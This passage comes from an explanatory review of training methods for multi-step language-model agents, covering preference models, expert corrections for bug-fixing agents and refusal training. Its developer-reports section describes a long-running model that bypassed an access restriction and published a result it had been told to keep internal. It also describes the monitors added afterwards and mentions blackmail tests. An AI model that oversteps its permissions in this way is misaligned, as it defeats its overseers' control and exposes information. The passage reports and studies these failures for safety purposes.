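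In their controlled experiments, a separate preference model judged generated responses more accurately than the one implicit in DPO. They used the separate model's predicted probabilities to train a language model on fixed data, without repeated rounds of new responses. The trained model performed comparably to one trained with repeated DPO, and training took about 42% less time. The finding is compatible with Song and colleagues' theory, which also attributes part of the difference to how each method represents rewards.

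These experiments mostly measured which responses a judge preferred. A higher win rate doesn't show that a model causes less harm, especially if the harm is rare.

### Expert corrections for software agents

An agent that fixes software bugs may take 80 steps, and one early mistake can send it into the wrong file for the rest of the task. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far such agents drift from the stronger model they were trained to imitate. They ran each model 50 times on ten problems, converted its history at every step into a list of numbers, and compared the distributions. The distance between the agents and the stronger model fell slightly over about the first ten steps, rose sharply until step 30 and then kept growing. Two random groups of the stronger model's runs stayed close together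 throughout.

To collect examples from the student's own states, they adapted the idea behind DAgger.

1. The student starts the task.
2. At a random step between 0 and 30, the expert takes over and finishes it.
3. A program keeps the run only if the repaired software passes its tests, and removes runs in which the agent repeated itself excessively.
4. The student trains on the expert's steps but not on its own.

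Because the switch is random, the student sometimes gets badly lost before the expert takes over, so the examples include states that ordinary corrections would have kept it out of. The method gives up DAgger's theoretical guarantee, but the expert completes each run, so the program can test the result.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter student | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
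| 3,000 expert demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs, also training on the student's own steps | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs, without removing repetitive ones | 36.4% |

The fifth row shows that reaching the right states is not enough if the recorded actions there are poor. Training on the student's own steps removed almost all of the benefit, even though every run had succeeded. Training entirely on the student's own successful runs made this model much worse. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter student, tested on a different set of problems, improved from 13.3% to 17%, and learning from its own steps made no difference.

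Switching to the expert later seemed to help slightly more. The success rate was 31.0% when the expert took over in steps 0 to 6, 32.4% in steps 7 to 15, and 32.6% in steps 16 to 30. The difference between the lowest and highest rates is eight bugs out of 500 test problems.

Keeping only successful runs introduces its own sampling bias. Corrected runs succeeded on 62.3% of the first set of training problems but only 12% of a harder set. If a developer attempted equal numbers of problems from each set, about 84% of the examples kept would come from the easier set.

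Lauffer and colleagues measured bug fixing rather than safety, and their expert was another model. Tests of the repaired software would also miss side effects, such as the deletion of a file that the tests never use. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) applies feedback on whole runs to safety more directly. Its method, MOSAIC, compares pairs of runs and trains an agent to decide explicitly whether to act or refuse. It reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50% in tests that differed from the training tasks.

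### What developers report about long-running agents

Reports from developers add evidence from real use, but not every failure they describe comes from flawed feedback. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model kept trying where earlier ones had given up. In one case it bypassed a restriction on outside access and published a result it had been told to share only internally. OpenAI paused access to the model.

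OpenAI attributes these incidents to the model's persistence, and to evaluations designed for shorter tasks, which had missed the behaviour. It doesn't attribute them to gaps in human feedback. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A forgotten instruction is more like a feature missing from the robot's state than a shortage of labels.

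The report does describe a coverage problem in testing. OpenAI argues that evaluations should match actual use in the kinds of tasks and the length of runs, and it built new evaluations from the failures it observed. Doing better on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use.

Some of the failures also fell outside the grid-world experiments' definition of a side effect, because a sequence of steps could do harm even though each step looked acceptable to a person judging it separately. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The replays covered known kinds of failure, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds.

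In a follow-up to its blackmail tests, Anthropic's researchers invented new situations in which a failure would plausibly cause harm, and ran models through simulations of them. They found further concerning behaviour despite substantial progress on the original tests. Like ReQueST's invented trajectories, the simulations can include situations that no deployed model has encountered, but only if a person or program has written them.
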